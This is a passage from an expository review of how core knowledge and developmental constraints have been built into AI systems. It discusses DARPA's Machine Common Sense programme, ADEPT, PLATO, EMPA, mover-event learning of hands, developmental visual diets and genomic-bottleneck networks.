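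Their point about writing is correct, but it does not apply to objects or agents, which animals have dealt with throughout their evolution. Lake and colleagues also had not claimed that knowledge of pen strokes is innate. The complaint about hand-picked knowledge is harder to answer. A designer who has no view on where an ingredient comes from can add whatever the task requires, and a program that succeeds with this help may not work on other tasks.

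Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind developed this objection in *Building machines that learn and think for themselves*. They agreed that intelligence requires rich models of the world, but wanted machines to build those models with as little human design as possible. They argued that physics and psychology are unusually easy to build in because engineers can draw on mature sciences, whereas they have no comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They also thought that if a network's long training counted against it, the years of experience that designers draw on to write a program's starting knowledge should count against the program.

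They were happy to build in general structure, such as convolution, attention and memory, so their preferred starting state is almost all mechanism, not a blank slate. Baldassarre, Santucci and colleagues (2017), in *The architecture challenge*, also stressed mechanism, but thought engineers would need to borrow it from the brain. In their view, much of the brain's intelligence lies in its architecture, and there are too many possible architectures for simulated evolution to find a good one unaided. Spelke and Blass instead urged engineers to begin with core knowledge.

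Chater and Oaksford objected instead to the content. *Theories or fragments?* (2017) argues that human knowledge is too patchy and contradictory to count as a set of intuitive theories. Most people feel they understand how a fridge stays cold, but can offer only scraps of an explanation when asked. Chater and Oaksford compare knowledge to case law, in which judges settle each new case by analogy with earlier ones and the results never add up to a single consistent theory.

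In *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017), their reply to the commentaries, Lake and his co-authors argue that even a poor understanding of fridges is probably a causal model with gaps in it. Reasoning by analogy needs causal knowledge too, because a judge looks for a precedent with a similar offence, not a plaintiff with the same surname. They also point out that someone who has never seen a fridge can tell at once that it is heavy, rigid and lifeless. This last point is the most convincing, because Chater and Oaksford's examples concern what adults can explain, while the start-up software concerns what infants expect to see. A person can have firm expectations about solid objects without being able to explain any machine.

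The reply was less neutral than the original paper about whether to build in the ingredients or have a machine learn them. Lake and his co-authors doubted that genuine intuitive physics, intuitive psychology or compositionality would emerge from ordinary training in a fairly generic network. They thought it might take a search through different architectures, similar to evolution, which would need far more computation. They preferred to find out which starting knowledge works before asking how a machine might learn it.

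That order is sensible, because it is easier to look for a way of learning something once we know what has to be learned. Their doubts about generic networks had less support. They pointed to deep learning's slow progress on handwriting and Frostbite, but a network that has played only one Atari game has had no chance to learn about objects in general, so its failure is weak evidence about what a similar network could learn from broader experience.

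## How has core knowledge been written into AI systems?

In October 2018, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, used findings about infants to set targets for AI systems. Its call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), asked for computer models that would, within four years, match an 18-month-old's abilities with objects, agents and places. DARPA took these three domains from Spelke's theory and gave less attention to number, geometry and the social world. A separate part of the programme funded systems that would learn everyday facts by reading the web.

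David Gunning, who started the programme, had set out the reasoning a few days earlier in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), which charts what infants can do at each age and puts the label "innate" at the head of each of the three domains. But DARPA's call used core knowledge to test the finished system and left its starting state open. Teams could write the knowledge in advance, have a model learn everything from scratch or mix the two, and their models did not have to reach the milestones in the order infants do.

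The models had to pass at three levels. They had to show surprise at impossible events, learn the properties of a new object, agent or place, and solve problems. DARPA set the following targets for the share of milestones at which a model should match human performance:

| Year | Showing the right expectations | Learning from experience | Solving problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – | – |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | – |
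| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% |

DARPA said it did not intend to cut funding based on these figures. A harder problem was that the targets were only as reliable as the infant research behind them. Gunning cited Hamlin for one milestone, inferring whether one agent is helping or hindering another. ManyBabies 4 later failed to find that infants prefer helpers, so it is unclear whether a machine needs this ability to match an infant.

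### Testing machines as psychologists test infants

*Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programme's evaluators built their tests by varying one feature of a scene at a time, as a psychologist would. In a test of continuous motion, an object slid straight across a room, slid towards or away from the viewer, or flew through the air. It either moved normally or vanished for a moment on the way. The room had two screens or none, and the object was either familiar from training or new. These features combined to make 24 kinds of scene (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), so the evaluators could see whether, for example, the screens or the unfamiliar object caused a model to fail.

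The evaluators also limited what the teams could train their systems on. Infants do not see physically impossible events in everyday life, such as a drawbridge swinging through a box, so the evaluators supplied a program that generated only possible scenes. The program also left out some of the shapes, sizes and movements used in the test.

On possible scenes, the models did better when nothing hid the object, and better when objects moved in straight paths than when they were thrown. All the models labeled possible scenes impossible more often than they labeled impossible scenes possible, and the evaluators found this bias in every test of objects they had run. A model that labeled every scene impossible would get a perfect score on the impossible scenes, so a high score on those scenes is not very informative unless the model also labels ordinary events possible.

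The programme also produced tests of social understanding. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues gave the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of tasks about the reasons behind people's actions, to 11-month-olds and to neural networks that had learned from data. The networks failed to capture what the infants knew.

DARPA's (2022) progress report gave no figures for the infant milestones and was mostly about robots. A four-legged robot adjusted its gait to changing ground, a two-legged one walked while carrying sloshing liquid, and a robot hand picked up unfamiliar objects more than 93% of the time, compared with 78% for existing methods. These results are useful, but they are better evidence for simulated practice than for core knowledge, because the robots learned the skills by practising in simulation and DARPA doesn't credit any of them to built-in knowledge of objects or agents.

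### A physics engine that can be surprised

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes ADEPT, a system that measures how surprising a video is. The researchers, including Spelke, Tenenbaum and Ullman, gave ADEPT most of its knowledge in advance. A physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in a video game, supplied the assumptions that objects persist, follow continuous paths and block one another. ADEPT learned only how to find objects in an image.

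ADEPT's neural networks first outline each object and estimate its position, size, speed and rotation, treating it as either a thin slab (usually a screen) or a rounded blob. The system then uses the physics engine to predict the next moment from many guesses about the scene. Finally, it compares each prediction with the next image and gives more weight to the guesses whose predictions match. The rough shapes make unfamiliar objects easier to handle, and they also mean that ADEPT, like the 10-month-olds who saw a duck and a shoe, makes little use of what kind of thing an object is.

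ADEPT's surprise at an observation $o_t$ is

$$\text{surprise}_t=-\log\sum_m w_m\,P(o_t\mid s_m)$$

where $s_m$ is one guess about the scene and $w_m$ is its weight. The score for a whole video is its most surprising moment. The researchers also allowed a small chance that an object appears, vanishes or changes speed for no reason. Otherwise an impossible event would contradict every guess at once, and the system would lose track of the scene.

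Suppose a ball has rolled behind a screen. Guesses in which it is still there have 99% of the weight, and guesses in which it has vanished have 1%. The screen drops and there is no ball. The probability of seeing no ball is 0.001 if the ball is there (the camera might have missed it) and 0.9 if it is gone. The overall probability is therefore 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.01, and the surprise, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 4.6. If the ball had been visible, with the same two probabilities swapped, the surprise would have been only 0.1.

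After the empty view, about 90% of the weight moves to the guesses in which the ball is gone. This updates ADEPT's estimate for this ball only, because ADEPT cannot revise its physics engine. Its surprise at the next vanishing ball would be just as high even after a thousand others had vanished. Wood's chicks similarly did not adapt to a world where objects teleport.

The test had eight kinds of impossible event, most adapted from infant experiments. Smith and colleagues trained ADEPT on 1,000 videos of objects that never collided. Apart from the screens, none of the objects in the 1,512 test videos had appeared in training. They counted how often a system gave an impossible video a higher surprise score than a matched possible one, so guessing would score 50%. They compared ADEPT with three neural networks that predicted the videos without representing objects. The last column below gives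 the best score among the three networks for each event.

| Impossible event | ADEPT | Best of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| An object appears from nowhere behind a screen | 77% | 63% |
| An object vanishes behind a screen | 83% | 52% |
| A screen swings through an object, then swings back to reveal it | 73% | 84% |
| The same, but the video ends after the first swing | 79% | 81% |
| An object gets from one screen to another without crossing the gap | 79% | 77% |
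| An object visibly crosses the gap, but two objects turn out to be there | 80% | 82% |
| An object passes behind a screen too quickly | 76% | 60% |
| An object gets past a solid wall | 68% | 52% |
| All events | 79% | 63% |

ADEPT was the only system to beat chance on all eight events, although on four of them one of the networks did about as well or better. Sixty adults rated a sample of the videos. ADEPT came close to their performance on six of the events but fell well short on the other two, the wall and objects appearing from nowhere.

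Some of ADEPT's mistakes came from the way it compared predictions with images. When a ball turned up on the wrong side of a wall, the model sometimes treated this as a small measurement error, because it used only the distance between the ball's predicted and observed positions and did not take the wall into account.

This comparison cannot show which part of the built-in knowledge helped, because the three networks lacked ADEPT's object representations, its physics engine and its method of tracking several guesses.

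### Learning physics from ready-made objects

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues at DeepMind built knowledge of objects into their system, PLATO, and left it to learn the physics. They gave it the exact outline of every object in every video frame and told it which outlines belonged to the same object from one frame to the next. PLATO learned to compress each object into 16 numbers, then to predict those numbers for the next frame from the object's past and its interactions with the other objects.

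For comparison, they built a version that compressed the whole scene into a single code. To make the comparison fair, they made the code 128 numbers long, the same as PLATO's eight object codes together, and gave this version's predictor about four million more adjustable values than PLATO's. They cut and rejoined the test videos so that possible and impossible ones contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A system therefore had to remember what had happened earlier and could not succeed just by spotting an odd picture or a sudden jump.

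| What the impossible videos violate | PLATO | Version without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Direction of motion (inertia) | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Constancy of shape and other properties | 66% | 49% |

The version without objects was at chance on three of the five concepts, and its score for inertia varied widely from one training run to another. PLATO averaged 75% after training on only 50,000 short videos, or about 28 hours of footage. Before any training, its prediction error was no higher for impossible events than for possible ones, so its knowledge of physics did not come from the object outlines alone.

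PLATO shows that a learner that starts with objects can learn that they are solid, which Spelke's best-known argument does not rule out. But besides the ability to pick out objects, Piloto and colleagues gave PLATO information about which objects were the same over time, so it did not have to work out that the ball coming out from behind a screen is the ball that went in. That is a large part of what continuity means, so PLATO is stronger evidence that a learner can acquire solidity than that it can acquire persistence or continuity.

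PLATO's final knowledge also did not look much like an infant's. PLATO did as well on inertia as on solidity, while the infants in Spelke's experiments showed no sign of expecting inertia at 4 or 6 months. But Piloto and colleagues were not trying to imitate the course of development, and they warned against reading PLATO as a direct model of how children learn.

Networks can sometimes learn in the same order as infants with much less built in. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Emulating Human Developmental Stages with Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave their networks only a preference for simple solutions. The networks had to predict whether a cylinder would stay visible as it passed behind a screen with a section cut away. Infants first get this right when the whole middle of the screen is missing, then when only the bottom is missing, and last when only the top is missing. With more training examples,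 the networks mastered the three cases in the same order. Any learner that prefers simple rules may master the easier cases first, which would explain the order without core knowledge.

### Playing a game without recognisable objects

ADEPT and PLATO watched scenes but did not act in them. Researchers can use video games to test whether knowledge of objects also helps a learner to act, and to see how people play when they can't use that knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, collects a key and takes it to a door. They then made redrawn versions that hid what things were but kept the same layout and rules. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

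| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
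| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The version with every cue hidden was so hard that many people gave up, and the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to encourage players to finish. By comparison, turning the game so that things fell sideways increased the time to finish only to about three minutes.

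To check that the altered games were not just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a program on similar versions of a smaller game. The program learned by trial and error, with a bonus for curiosity. Hiding the objects or their meaning did not significantly affect its performance. It did much worse only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many moves. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, whose design builds in an assumption of visual similarity.

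They concluded that the most important assumption is that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the assumption that similar-looking things behave alike. They also noticed that infants acquire these assumptions before learning what particular objects are for. The evidence for the ranking is weaker than it looks, because the two most damaging changes were made to games that had already been altered. The decoys were added to a game that already had plain blocks, so they account for only 3.4 of the extra minutes, while the plain blocks account for 2.5. Making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes, the same as disguising the empty space. All four assumptions matter, and the differences between them are modest.

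Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and earned almost four times as much. As with Frostbite, the players were adults, so these results don't show which assumptions are innate.

### Learning the rules of a game in minutes

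The Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA) was an attempt to give a program the knowledge that such players bring. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program finds out by trial and error which actions lead to reward. EMPA instead works out the rules of the game and uses them to plan.

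Its built-in knowledge takes the form of a small language for describing games. In this language, a thing can stay still, fly like a missile, move at random, or be an agent that chases or avoids something. Things affect each other only when they touch, as in Spelke's contact principle, and a touch can have one of 14 kinds of effect, such as destroying or teleporting something. A game ends when the number of things of some kind reaches zero. For a game with ten kinds of thing, the language allows more than $3.6\times10^{37}$ sets of rules. EMPA has to find out which set is true:

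$$P(\theta\mid s,a)\propto P(s\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of rules, $s$ is what has happened on the screen and $a$ is what the player has done. EMPA's Bayesian prior is flat, meaning that it starts with every set of rules equally likely. In the earlier example with whole numbers, a learner with a flat prior could not generalise. EMPA can generalise because its language has no rules about single blocks, so if one red block destroys the player, all red blocks do. Its inductive bias lies entirely in which rules it can express.

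The other two parts of EMPA are closer to mechanism. To explore, it plans to touch kinds of things it has not yet touched. When it plans, it simulates the results of its actions and breaks a distant goal into nearer ones.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They drew everything as plain coloured blocks, so that nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured learning efficiency as

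$$\kappa=\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}}\times\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500, or 0.01. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than the human score on about two-thirds of them. An improved version of DQN, the network that had struggled with Frostbite, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player must carry a key to an exit past fast-moving creatures, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 steps. The improved DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

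The network was not designed to learn quickly, and Tsividis and colleagues say they did not mean it as a serious rival account of human learning. Comparing EMPA with weakened versions of itself was more informative. When the researchers replaced its curiosity-driven exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed about as many games as the network, even though it still had its whole language of objects, agents and goals. So in many games, the built-in content was of little use without a good way of deciding what to try next.

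EMPA also had an advantage over children because the games were written in the same language as its hypotheses, so the true rules were always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might not work as well in a world that this language describes less closely. They hoped to extend it with a richer language and more general ways of learning programs. An agent that could write its own rules as ordinary computer code, and revise them when they failed, would no longer depend on a list of 14 effects.

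Language models can write such code, but in 2025 they were still worse than people at working out unfamiliar game-like worlds. PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* describes AutumnBench, a test with 43 small grid worlds, most with about five types of object. Players had to predict what they could not see, plan ahead and notice when the rules changed. The 517 human participants consistently outperformed Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

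### Who finds the objects?

Critics have long objected that systems of this kind work only because someone else has already divided the world into objects. EMPA's designers gave it a list of the objects, their positions and their collisions, so it did not have to process the screen image. PLATO received perfect object outlines. Even Binz and Endres, who built in little, put the floor, the cylinder and the screen into separate channels of the image.

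Being given the exact location of every object seems to have helped PLATO. Piloto and colleagues tested it, without retraining, on three of ADEPT's events. It scored 97% on the one in which a screen swings through an object and back, compared with ADEPT's 73%, and 77% on the one with the wall, compared with ADEPT's 68%. ADEPT had the much harder task of locating the objects itself, and some of its errors with the swinging screen arose because it misestimated how far the screen had turned. Differences in training and scoring may also explain part of the gap.

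The objection also matters for the theory of core knowledge, because a system that is given objects as input does not have to solve the problem at the centre of Spelke's argument, which is how a child divides a scene into objects.

Piloto and colleagues accepted that PLATO had privileged information, and pointed to newer methods that find and follow objects without labels. *X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that infers from video what hidden objects are doing, without labels for them, and can draw the hidden part of the scene to explain an event. This answers the objection about privileged information for objects that go out of sight, but not for the cluttered scenes that infants see every day.

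Other researchers no longer supply their models with predefined objects. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a model that learns directly from pixels and whose measured surprise rises when an object teleports. However, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests that visual data alone may not be enough to learn intuitive physics.

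## How have starting mechanisms and growth schedules been built into AI systems?

An engineer can constrain how a network learns and let it learn about objects and physics from data, instead of building in that knowledge. The most familiar such constraint is convolution, which fixes the pattern of connections before the network sees any images and so rules out many connections it could otherwise have had.

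If a network's first layer detects 32 small patterns, such as edges at different angles, at every position in a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, it needs 28 × 28 × 32 = 25,088 units. A convolutional layer reduces the number of weights by connecting each unit to only a small patch, here 5 by 5 pixels, and by using the same set of weights for all the units that detect the same pattern.

| Wiring of the layer | Weights to learn |
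|---|---|
| Every unit sees every pixel | 784 × 25,088 = 19,668,992 |
| Every unit sees only a 5-by-5 patch | 25 × 25,088 = 627,200 |
| The same, and units looking for the same pattern share weights | 25 × 32 = 800 |

The first saving makes sense only if nearby pixels tend to belong together, and the second only if a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A fully connected layer could reach the same solution by setting most of its weights to zero and making the rest match, but it would have to learn this from examples, and many other settings would fit those examples equally well. *Training the Untrainable* notes that fully connected networks overfit on object recognition, meaning they fit the training pictures but do badly on new ones.

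The same work describes a way for one network to acquire, through training, useful biases from another network's architecture. The network learns its task while also making the activity in each of its layers resemble that of a "guide" network with a different architecture. *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential*, an article from MIT's computer science department, reports that even an untrained guide can pass on useful biases. Such a guide has learned nothing about objects, so the benefit must come from its architecture.

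### A signal that picks out hands

Convolution leaves open which patterns matter. Infants learn about hands in their first months, although hands are small, keep changing shape and seldom stand out. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, showed how a program could learn to recognise them from video without any labels. (Shimon Ullman is a different researcher from Tomer Ullman, who played Frostbite.)

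Their program starts with a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving region of the image makes a still region move or change on contact. The detector divides the image into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and registers an event when a cell goes through four stages:

1. The cell is stable for at least two seconds.
2. Motion flows into it and out again within a second.
3. It is stable again for at least two seconds.
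4. It looks different from before.

When a hand takes a cup off a table, the cell where the cup stood goes through all four stages. If the hand only passes over the table, the cell looks the same afterwards, so the detector does not respond. The detector requires no model of hands and no information about where one object ends and another begins.

The program treats the area around each event as a picture of a hand. It trained a classifier on 2,500 of these pictures, about 65% of which actually showed hands, and 2,500 random patches from nearby. The classifier's detections were correct 97% of the time, but it found only 2% of the hands in the video, mostly ones that were grasping something.

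To find more hands, the program followed each detected hand for up to two seconds, which showed it the same hand in new shapes. It also learned where hands usually are relative to the face and other body parts. It then used familiar poses to recognise hands with unfamiliar shapes, and familiar shapes to learn new poses. After three rounds of this, it did nearly as well as a version trained on hands that people had labelled.

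Ullman and colleagues also tried other ways of finding hands to learn from:

| What the program picked out | Share of its 2,500 best candidates that were hands |
|---|---|
| Regions that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |
| Features typical of images of people | 1.8% |
| Regions with fast motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

The comparison with fast motion is slightly unfair, because half of the fast-motion candidates came from a film of people walking without handling anything. But even if all the hands came from the other film, they would make up only about a third of its candidates. A detector trained on film of an adult's own hands, taken from a camera near the head, also did poorly on other people's freely moving hands. It was right about 15% of the time at the setting where the mover-based detector was right 97% of the time.

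The program also learned from mover events to judge where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the direction from the face to the event is a good guess at where they are looking. The program finds the face with a ready-made detector and stores it with that direction. For a new face, it averages the directions stored with the ten most similar faces, giving closer matches more weight. Ullman and colleagues tested it on each of eight actors after training it on the other seven, and its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same images. They excluded 80 of the 887 images because the detector missed the face or both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees, so the test left out some of the hardest cases.

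The mover detector lies between mechanism and content. It detects only one kind of event, contact that causes a change, so it resembles Spelke's contact principle. But it does not describe a hand or predict what a hand will do. It only selects examples for a general learner, much as a chick's crude attraction to animals guides what the chick will imprint on. Ullman and colleagues conclude that a complex concept may be "neither learned on its own nor innate".

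They also suggest an experiment that could distinguish this account from a built-in idea of a hand. Under this account, infants who often saw a mechanical device moving objects should come to expect of it what they expect of hands. They would have no reason to do so if their idea of a hand were built in.

The program is weaker evidence about real infants. It learned from about 65 minutes of film shot with a fixed camera, most of it of actors at a table. An infant's head moves, which would make it much harder for any part of the image to stay stable for two seconds. The program also relied on a face detector, motion tracking and a built-in link between hands and faces. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether sensitivity to mover events is innate or learned very early.

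### Learning one concept before another

In a follow-up, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested whether an early concept makes later ones easier to learn. The task came from a 1998 infant experiment by Amanda Woodward. An actor goes to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the network predicts whether the actor will next go left or right. Actors that are people or animals go to the same object as before, while inanimate actors such as suitcases repeat their earlier path.

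One network received a label showing whether the actor was animate, but no information about what the label implied. After 320 training sequences it predicted perfectly, while a network without the label reached about 80%. With four times as much data, the second network reached only 87%.

The label is especially valuable in this task. Because the objects always swap places, animate actors change sides and inanimate ones do not. Neither the actor's previous side nor its animacy helps on its own. This is the same problem as judging whether two inputs differ, which Elman used to show how a network can get stuck. A network that has to discover animacy for itself gets little early evidence that animacy matters, while a network given the label starts with half of the solution.

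A later experiment made a fairer comparison. One network first learned to recognise animate actors from 320 examples in which the actor either moved by itself or stayed still. After 640 more examples, it predicted almost perfectly. Another network received the same kinds of information all at once and reached about 60% with 640 examples, 74% with twice as many and 85% with the largest set. Learning in stages helped, but the researchers had decided that animacy should come first. In a child, that order would have to come from evolution or some earlier learning.

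A model with enough experience may not need separate lessons. Treger and Ullman gave a video version of the task to adults and to eight general-purpose AI models. Adults were right 75% of the time about animate actors and 81% about inanimate ones. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 85% and 88% without special training, but most of the other models did significantly worse than people on at least one type of actor.

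### Seeing badly at first

An engineer can also change a network's input as it trains, without changing its architecture or learning rule. Newborns have blurred vision, weak colour vision and little sensitivity to contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how all three improve from birth to age 25 and altered a network's training images to match. In their main version, each pass through the training images represented two months of life.

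For acuity, they blurred the images. For colour, they mixed a grey copy of each image with the original and gradually increased the share of the original. Contrast was more complicated. Any image is a sum of wave-like patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall layout to fine ones that carry detail. At age $t$ in months, the researchers removed every pattern with less power than

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

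Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, $C_t$ is sensitivity to contrast on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. If $\beta$ is 0.0001 and $C_t$ is 0 at birth, the network initially loses every pattern with less than 1/10,000 of the strongest pattern's power. When $C_t$ is 0.5 and $t$ is twice $\lambda$, it loses only patterns with less than 1/40,000 of that power.

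The researchers wanted to know whether networks would come to recognise objects by shape, as people do. Most image networks depend more on texture. They tend to label a picture with the outline of an aeroplane and the skin of an elephant as "elephant". Shape bias is the share of shape-or-texture choices that match the shape, and adults score about 0.96.

| What developed during training | Shape bias |
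|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary sharp images) | 0.34 |
| Acuity alone | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity alone | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.44 means little, but the effect of contrast is too large to dismiss. Earlier research focused on blur. Lu and colleagues explain that blur removes fine detail but keeps faint, broad patterns, which carry little information about shape. The contrast filter removes faint patterns and keeps the strong ones that form an object's outline.

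Networks trained on the full diet were also more accurate on damaged images. At high levels of damage, they were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with other faults, such as heavy compression. Under one strong adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image designed to fool a network, they were 39% accurate, compared with 11% for ordinary networks.

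The order of the images mattered as well as their variety. When the researchers shuffled the stages of development, the network saw the same range of blurred and faded images but developed a weaker shape bias. This supports the general idea of Elman's "starting small", but the benefit is different. Elman's network learned its task better, whereas the main version of the visual diet lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4.3 percentage points and mainly changed which solution the network found. A version that matured twice as fast had a weaker shape bias, about 0.70, but was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (65% compared with 63%).

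The infant data fixed the general course of development, but Lu and colleagues chose how strongly it affected the images. They tried combinations of three settings on a small set of images and selected versions partly by their shape bias. The same settings then worked on two larger sets and in eight other architectures, so the result does not depend on one lucky combination. It shows that poor early vision can make a learner rely more on shape. It is harder to establish whether this happens in infants, though they point to children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising configurations even after surgery.

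### Fitting a brain into a genome

Schedules and wiring patterns take little information to specify, which matters if genes have to supply them. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in 2019 that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. He and his colleagues made this comparison between genome size and wiring information precise in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

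A tiny worm, *C. elegans*, has no such problem. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, and a grid showing which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs only 302², or about 90,000. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons. It takes about 33 bits to pick out one of them, so if each neuron had 3,000 connections, a full list would need

$$10^{10}\times 3{,}000\times 33\approx 10^{15}\text{ bits}$$

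Shuvaev and colleagues estimate the human genome's capacity at around $10^9$ bits, about a million times too few to specify the brain's connections. *Lost in translation* gives a smaller gap, with $6\times10^9$ bits for the genome and $10^{14}$ for the brain's synapses, but the genome's capacity is still more than ten thousand times too small.

The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether short rules could also produce a network that performs a useful task before any learning. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits, and the small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection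 between them.

To find good rules, the researchers started the large network with random weights and repeated three steps:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximation.

For reading handwritten digits, the researchers repeated this process 500 times. The small network is too small to store every weight, so the process favours solutions that a short rule can describe. The researchers then tested the large network with the generated weights and no further training. Guessing would score 10% on both tasks below.

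| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first case, 1,973 parameters specified a network with 636,010 parameters. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to chance, so the ability depended on which connections had which weights.

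This weakens Elman and colleagues' case against innate knowledge, because their case depends on genes not specifying the cortex's connections in detail. A short rule can produce detailed, useful connections without a gene for each one. The size of the genome limits innate content to what short rules can express but does not rule it out.

The experiment achieved a thousandfold compression, far short of the millionfold compression that a human cortex would need. The procedure also differs from evolution, because what the large network learns passes directly into its "genes". Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did it for efficiency. In the digit task, each pixel's label also gave its position in the image, so the small network did not have to discover which pixels were neighbours.

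On the photographs, the compressed network started well but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy. Like the learner in the odds example that began at 9 to 1, it had a head start but not a better way of learning. A head start could also be a handicap on a different task, as when a network whose initial weights let it read digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random initial weights.

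Some of the inherited structure was general enough to help with a new task. Shuvaev and colleagues reused parts of the photograph network for reading house numbers. When they generated only the first layer from its compressed form, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the original layer. Inheriting the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers seem to provide tools that work for many images, while later layers hold knowledge about particular categories, so a single genome can supply both mechanism and content.

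A simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. With networks compressed about fivefold, it learned only conventional running, and it adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%.

### Turning a prior into starting weights

Shuvaev and colleagues used a task to find good starting weights. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) instead began with an explicit prior and tried to transfer it to a neural network. They wanted to combine the strengths of Bayesian models and neural networks in one system. Bayesian models can learn from few examples but are too slow for large amounts of ordinary language, while neural networks can handle that much language but need many examples.

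They first defined a prior over artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Rules combine simple operations, such as "one or more copies of", and a rule that uses fewer operations has a higher prior probability. They then drew languages from this prior and used them to adjust a network's starting weights $\theta$. In each of 25,000 rounds, a copy of the network briefly learned one language $L$ and took a test on new strings. The starting weights then changed in the direction that would have reduced the copy's test error:

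$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{Error}_L\big(\text{Train}_L(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\text{Train}_L(\theta)$ is the copy after its brief training, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. In an invented example, a network has one weight, whose right value is 2 for half of all languages and 6 for the other half, and brief training moves the weight halfway to the right value. A network that starts at 0 ends up 1 away from the right value for the first half and 3 away for the second. One that starts at 4 ends up 1 away for both, so the process would settle near 4.

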